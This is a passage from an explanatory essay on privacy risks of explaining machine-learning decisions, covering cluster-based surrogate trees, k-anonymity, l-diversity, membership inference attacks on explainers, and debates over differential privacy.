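High-scoring attributes seem to hurt accuracy. When the researchers removed the attributes that scored above 10% and retrained one of their networks, its accuracy rose from 96.55% to 99.67% on data from body sensors, and from 82.28% to 84.15% on census data. Removing random attributes lowered accuracy. Removing the top attribute according to LIME helped less, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because it removed one attribute while the researchers' method removed two from the sensor data and four from the census data.

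Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer also report "fidelity", but they use the word for the gap in accuracy between the forest and the black-box model, which is at most 6.71 percentage points. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 cases right have a gap of zero, yet they can disagree on as many as 200 cases if they get different cases wrong. The 6.71 points therefore can't be compared with the 90% and 97% in the 2019 paper.

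The group mainly uses the forests in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A participant can track the importance scores after each round of training and treat a sudden jump as a sign that someone has tampered with the model. On the census data, this method caught more than 90% of attacks in all but one setting, with a false alarm rate of up to 18%. It did poorly on the sensor data when attackers submitted random values, which barely affected the model. *GLOR-FLEX*, by Haffar, Naretto and colleagues, also covers federated learning but uses rules for the explanations.

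People who do want to read a forest may be better off grouping its trees. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes a tool that groups similar trees and shows each group's attributes and rules. A user study in the paper supports the approach.

### Why not use a readable model from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who may have no way of knowing. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful attributes such as income and debt.

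The 2019 experiment is a partial reply, because the single tree was almost six points less accurate than the network and, with 2,935 nodes, too large to read. But the authors don't mention pruning it. A tree that grows without limit tends to fit quirks of its training data, and cutting it back often makes it both smaller and more accurate. The artificial attributes also have no meaning, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of data Rudin has in mind.

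Confalonieri and colleagues have better evidence, from real loan data. Their network was 85.98% accurate, while a tree trained directly on the data was 80.48% accurate. The trees that standard Trepan extracted from the network reached 82.43% and were about half as complex as the direct tree. So training a black-box model first can be worthwhile even if the goal is a readable model.

The bank would still have to choose which model makes the decisions. If it used an extracted tree, it would make about 35 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than with the network, but the tree explaining each applicant's decision would also be the one that made it. If it kept the network and used the tree only to explain, about 72 applicants in 1,000 would get an explanation that contradicts their decision.

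The bank could do the same with Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer's small trees. In their experiment, deciding by the nearest tree would have added about 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases and avoided about 1,000 contradictions. If small clusters did reach 93.4%, as one of their statements implies, the bank would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy and would hardly need the network.

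## What a released explanation can reveal about the training data

Anyone who asks the bank for an explanation receives a centroid and a decision tree, both made from other people's records. The 2019 paper claims k-anonymity for the centroid but not for the tree.

### The centroid

A centroid is an average, so it doesn't show anyone's record, but someone who knows every other record in the cluster can calculate the missing one. If three people have incomes of 60, 66 and 75, the centroid is 67 and the total is 201, so someone who knows the first two incomes can subtract them from the total to get the third. In a cluster of 200 people, they would have to know 199 incomes, so this is a problem only for very small k.

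A larger k gives less protection against a second problem, which Domingo-Ferrer (2025) describes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* An attacker who can only narrow a person down to k records can still learn a confidential value if it is nearly the same in all of them. Microaggregation makes this likely because it groups people who are alike. The lower the sum of squared distances within the clusters, the better the clustering, but the more closely the centroids reveal people's values. Suppose a neighbour can tell from a woman's age, job and town that she belongs to the cluster {10, 12, 14}. He can then learn her income to within €2,000 from the centroid.

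### The tree

The tree in the worked example splits at 32, halfway between the incomes of two real applicants. Tree-building software commonly puts splits at such midpoints, so anyone who knows that the applicant just below the split earned 30 can work out that the one just above earned 34. The end point labelled "refuse" also describes just one person.

Real trees can have end points nearly as small. A tree with 99 nodes has 50 end points, so if it comes from a cluster of 200 people, each end point covers four people on average. A tree with 19 nodes has 10 end points, with an average of 20 people each. Small trees are therefore better for both privacy and readability, and the depth limit in the 2020 paper by Sánchez and colleagues helps with both. But the limit doesn't guarantee a minimum number of people at each end point. For example, the tree that splits at 32 has a depth of one and still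 singles out the applicant on 30.

A more direct fix would be to require a minimum number of people at each end point, which most tree software allows. The bank would then need bigger clusters. With a minimum of k, the tree for a cluster of exactly k people can't have any tests, because the first would split the cluster into groups that are too small. A tree with eight end points and at least 20 people at each needs a cluster of at least 160. Clusters of that size may be acceptable, since Pensa and colleagues often got their best fidelity with very large clusters.

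### When everyone in a cluster has the same label

k-anonymity prevents an outsider from telling which of k records belongs to a person. This doesn't help her if all k records contain the same secret. Everyone in the cluster {10, 12, 14} was refused, and its tree consists of the word "refuse". A neighbour who knows that a man in the data earned about 12 can't tell which record is his, but learns that the bank refused him. If the labels were diagnoses instead of loan decisions, the neighbour would learn the diagnosis.

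The usual remedy is l-diversity, which Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed in the 2000s. Its simplest form requires each group to contain at least l different values of the confidential attribute. With only two possible decisions, l can be at most 2, so every cluster would need at least one refused and one approved applicant.

In the example, the officers refused everyone with an income up to 30 and approved everyone with an income of 34 or more. Wherever the bank divides the income range, one side therefore contains only refusals or only approvals. To group neighbouring incomes and satisfy l-diversity, the bank must put all nine applicants in one cluster, which leaves a single global tree and no local ones.

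Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer thought these one-word trees, which appear when k is small, might explain why the smallest clusters gave slightly better accuracy, but they do not discuss what the trees disclose. A bank that follows their advice to choose the smallest k that gives enough privacy will therefore tend towards the clusters that disclose the most labels. A depth limit does not change the one-word trees, because they have no tests to remove.

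Mixed clusters don't fully solve the problem either, because a tree is built to separate the refused from the approved. The cluster {30, 34, 38} contains both decisions, but its tree classifies all three people correctly, so anyone who knows a member's income can use the tree to find the decision. To protect the members, the bank would need both decisions at each end point of the tree. The tree would then be wrong about some of the people it was trained on, and an outsider could no longer be sure about any of them. The depth limit helps here, because a shallow tree often has to stop while its end points are still mixed.

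If the bank refuses nearly everyone who earns 12, the neighbour could guess the man's result from the tree even if the man's record had never been in the data, so this is not really a leak. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that an attack threatens privacy only if it discloses something beyond what population statistics already show. That seems right, because a tree that captures a broad pattern does little harm to the people whose records trained it. The risk is greater when an end point is built around one unusual applicant, since it may reveal something about her in particular.

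### Attacks on surrogate trees

Membership inference is the standard way to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its training data. The attacker has someone's record and tries to work out whether it was in the data. Success can be harmful in itself. For instance, if everyone in the data has HIV, the attacker learns that this person has it.

The attack works because models tend to behave differently on records they have seen. In the original version, from 2017, the attacker trains several imitations of the model on her own data. She knows which records each imitation learned from, so she can train a classifier to tell seen records from unseen ones by how confident the imitations are, and then use it on the real model. A later version needs only the model's decisions. The attacker makes many small changes to the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the decision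 rarely changes. A third version, ALOA, works the same way but requires no knowledge of the data except the number of attributes.

In *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers* (2022), Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti used two data sets to try the original attack on a random forest and on two kinds of tree that explained it. The attack recognised more of the training records through the trees than through the forest. In their larger study, *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (2025), they tried all three attacks on random forests and neural networks, with three data sets of 30,000 to 150,000 records. The global explanations came from Trepan, which trains a tree on a black-box model's decisions. For comparison, the researchers attacked an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the data.

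The table gives the share of training records that the original attack recognised when the attacker knew almost nothing about the data:

| Data set | Neural network | Trepan's tree | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32% | 76% | 66% |
| Bank customers | 23% | 69% | 70% |
| Artificial | 33% | 90% | 98% |

High shares alone don't show that an attack works, since an attack that called everyone a member would score 100%. With Trepan's tree on the census data, the attacker was right 78% of the time when she called someone a member. If half of the records she tested were members, this implies that she also wrongly labeled about 21% of the non-members as members. The trees clearly leak more than the networks do, but in a population where only one person in ten is a member, an attacker with the same error rates would be right just 28% of the time when she called someone a member.

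For local explanations, Naretto and colleagues used LORE, a method that generates cases similar to the person's (10,000 in this experiment), runs the black-box model on them and trains trees on its decisions. The researchers attacked many of these explanations at once and combined the results. They conclude that local explanations expose people about as much as the black-box model or less, whereas global ones expose them more. The individual results are more mixed. In all six comparisons where the attacker had data similar to the training data, the original attack recognised more members through the local explanations, while ALOA recognised fewer.

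Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer's trees are local, like LORE's, but that doesn't show they are safe, because they learn from real records with the true labels rather than from synthetic records. In that respect they are closer to the ordinary tree in the table, which exposed far more members than the neural network did on all three data sets. That tree covered the whole data set, however, and Naretto and colleagues did not attack trees built on clusters, so how much those leak is unknown.

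The number of explanations an attacker can collect also matters. When researchers tested ALOA on LORE's explanations, the attack improved as they added explanations, up to about 80. To see every tree in the 2019 experiment, an attacker would have to pose as about 1,000 different applicants with the smallest clusters, but would need only two well-chosen applications with the largest. Larger clusters aren't necessarily worse for privacy, though, because each of their trees covers many more people.

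### Explanations that contain real records

The centroid seems to reveal less about the training data than some of the alternatives. In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) designed attacks on seven explanation methods and tested them on census and heart-disease data. Half of the records they tested were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

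One method explains a decision about a person by showing the most similar records in the training data. An attack that used these explanations to guess whether someone was in the training data was right every time, because a member's most similar record is her own. Replacing that record with the average of k people's records, as microaggregation does, stops this attack.

SHAP scores each attribute's contribution to a decision. The attack on it was also highly accurate in every test, but the attacker had a plot of the scores for everyone in the training data and only had to check whether the target's scores appeared on it. A third method, DiCE, shows an applicant similar cases that got the opposite decision. When the researchers set it to choose those cases from the training data, the attack was right more than 60% of the time. The paper's abstract also lists LIME, but the experiments covered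 neither LIME nor surrogate trees.

Müssener and colleagues consider an explanation dangerous if it contains at least one unprocessed value from the training data. Domingo-Ferrer and Blanco-Justicia's method does well by that definition, because centroids and midpoints are both processed values. But the split at 32 shows that the definition misses some risks.

The method is hard to classify because it combines a decision tree with a centroid. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies of these risks. They count decision trees among the models that people can read directly, and put explanations by example, real or invented, in a separate category. By those definitions, a bank that releases a tree and a centroid gives both kinds of explanation and has to check each for leaks.

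### Differential privacy

The main alternative to k-anonymity is differential privacy, which could protect the tree as well as the centroid. The bank would add random noise while building whatever it releases, so that no one person's record has much influence on the result. Let M be the noisy procedure, D and D′ any two data sets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

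Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, no result is more than 1.11 times as likely with a woman's record as without it. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the data can't raise that estimate above 52.5% by studying the result. With ε at 1, the attacker could reach 73%, and with ε at 10, the guarantee is practically worthless.

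Domingo-Ferrer and his colleagues have long objected that differential privacy reduces accuracy too much. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* (2020) criticises its use in machine learning, and the group's federated-learning paper cites the loss of accuracy as a reason to look for other defences. According to Domingo-Ferrer, settings strict enough to give meaningful privacy can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. He also cites *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), in which Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and others found through experiments that ordinary techniques against overfitting, which stop a model from learning the quirks of its training data, could give a better balance of privacy, accuracy and computing time than differential privacy.

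Defenders of differential privacy reply that its guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who uses a method not yet invented. An experiment can only show that particular attacks failed. Domingo-Ferrer himself quotes a 2019 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted random sequences in the training data of language models. Techniques against overfitting did not stop the models from memorising the sequences. Differential privacy stopped it completely, but made the models somewhat less accurate.

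He answers that the test was too pessimistic because random sequences are outliers, which are unusually easy to detect. He adds, fairly, that Carlini and colleagues did not look for the best settings of the other techniques. But the argument about outliers is strange coming from him, because outliers are the people who most need protection. He says in the same paper that unusual combinations of attributes are more sensitive than common ones, and microaggregation is valuable largely because it never leaves an unusual applicant in a group of her own.

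The objection about accuracy is also weaker for explanations than for models. The bank could add noise to the trees and leave the network alone. Its loan decisions would be as good as before, although the trees would match them less often. (The network could still leak information through its decisions.)

Differential privacy would be difficult to apply to small clusters. To publish a count of refused applicants with ε at 0.1, the bank would typically have to add or subtract about 10 people. This would make the count useless in a cluster of 20 but would barely matter in a cluster of 5,000. A bank that wanted differential privacy would therefore need large clusters and shallow trees.

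Microaggregation can reduce the noise that the centroids need. If the clusters stay the same, changing one person's record moves the average of k people by only 1/k of that change. Soria-Comas and colleagues used this idea with a weaker standard, individual differential privacy, which protects the people in the actual data set rather than in every possible one. They report strong privacy with little loss of accuracy in later analyses. So the group does not reject noise altogether. A similar method might work for the explanations, although the trees would also need noise.

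### How serious are these attacks in practice?

In 2019, Domingo-Ferrer treated leaks from surrogate models as one of the main risks of explaining a decision. He now thinks that researchers and regulators exaggerate the privacy risks of machine learning in general, and that unnecessary defences could hold back European AI companies.

His main argument against membership inference is a dilemma. Suppose Alice wants to know whether the training data included her neighbour Neil, and finds that they contained a record matching what she knows about him. If the data cover only part of the population, the record might belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it's his. If the data cover everyone, Alice already knew that Neil was included. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone who matches his description has a similar income.

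The second half of the dilemma fails when belonging to the population is itself sensitive, as with a register of every HIV patient in a country. The register covers its whole population, but Alice doesn't know whether Neil belongs to it, and finding him there would tell her that he has HIV. The first half depends on how much Alice knows. If she knows only Neil's age and job, he can easily deny the match. His denial is less plausible if she knows 15 attributes, because few other people would share them all.

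Jebreel and colleagues review 13 well-known attacks, which earlier researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and data set. They check whether each attack worked on a model that was not overfitted, whether that model was nearly as accurate as the best available, whether the attack was reliable, and whether it took a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models, meaning their accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on the training data than on new data.

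The review's strongest point is that researchers usually test attacks on an equal mix of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look more reliable than they are. In one early test, 97% of the people labelled as members were members. If only 10% of the people tested had been members, this would have fallen to 78%. The same correction makes the results on Trepan's trees less alarming.

But the reviewers require at least 95%, and a person can suffer harm from much less. An insurer or employer who is 78% sure that someone has HIV may well act on it. Some attacks are also very reliable for a few people. RMIA, an attack from 2024, recognised about 2% of the members of a collection of photographs with no false alarms, and the model was not overfitted by the reviewers' standard. The attack failed their test because the model was 7 points less accurate than the best one and the attack took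 too much computing, but it still exposed those members.

The review covers attacks on neural networks, and small trees lack some of the protection that it says networks have. Anyone can easily inspect a tree, and trees are also prone to overfitting. The global tree from the 2019 experiment was 88.37% accurate on new data. If it fitted its training data perfectly, as trees usually do when nothing limits their growth, its training accuracy was 11.6 points higher, and Jebreel and colleagues would class it as overfitted. The trees in the clusters probably have the same problem unless the bank limits their depth.

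Domingo-Ferrer and his colleagues now recommend defences that target the risky features of the data, including l-diversity and sampling (using only some of the available records). To apply both to its explanations, the bank could train the trees on a random half of its old loans, so that nobody could be sure whether a given applicant's record was used, and keep many varied records at every end point. This would make the trees less accurate but wouldn't change the network's decisions.
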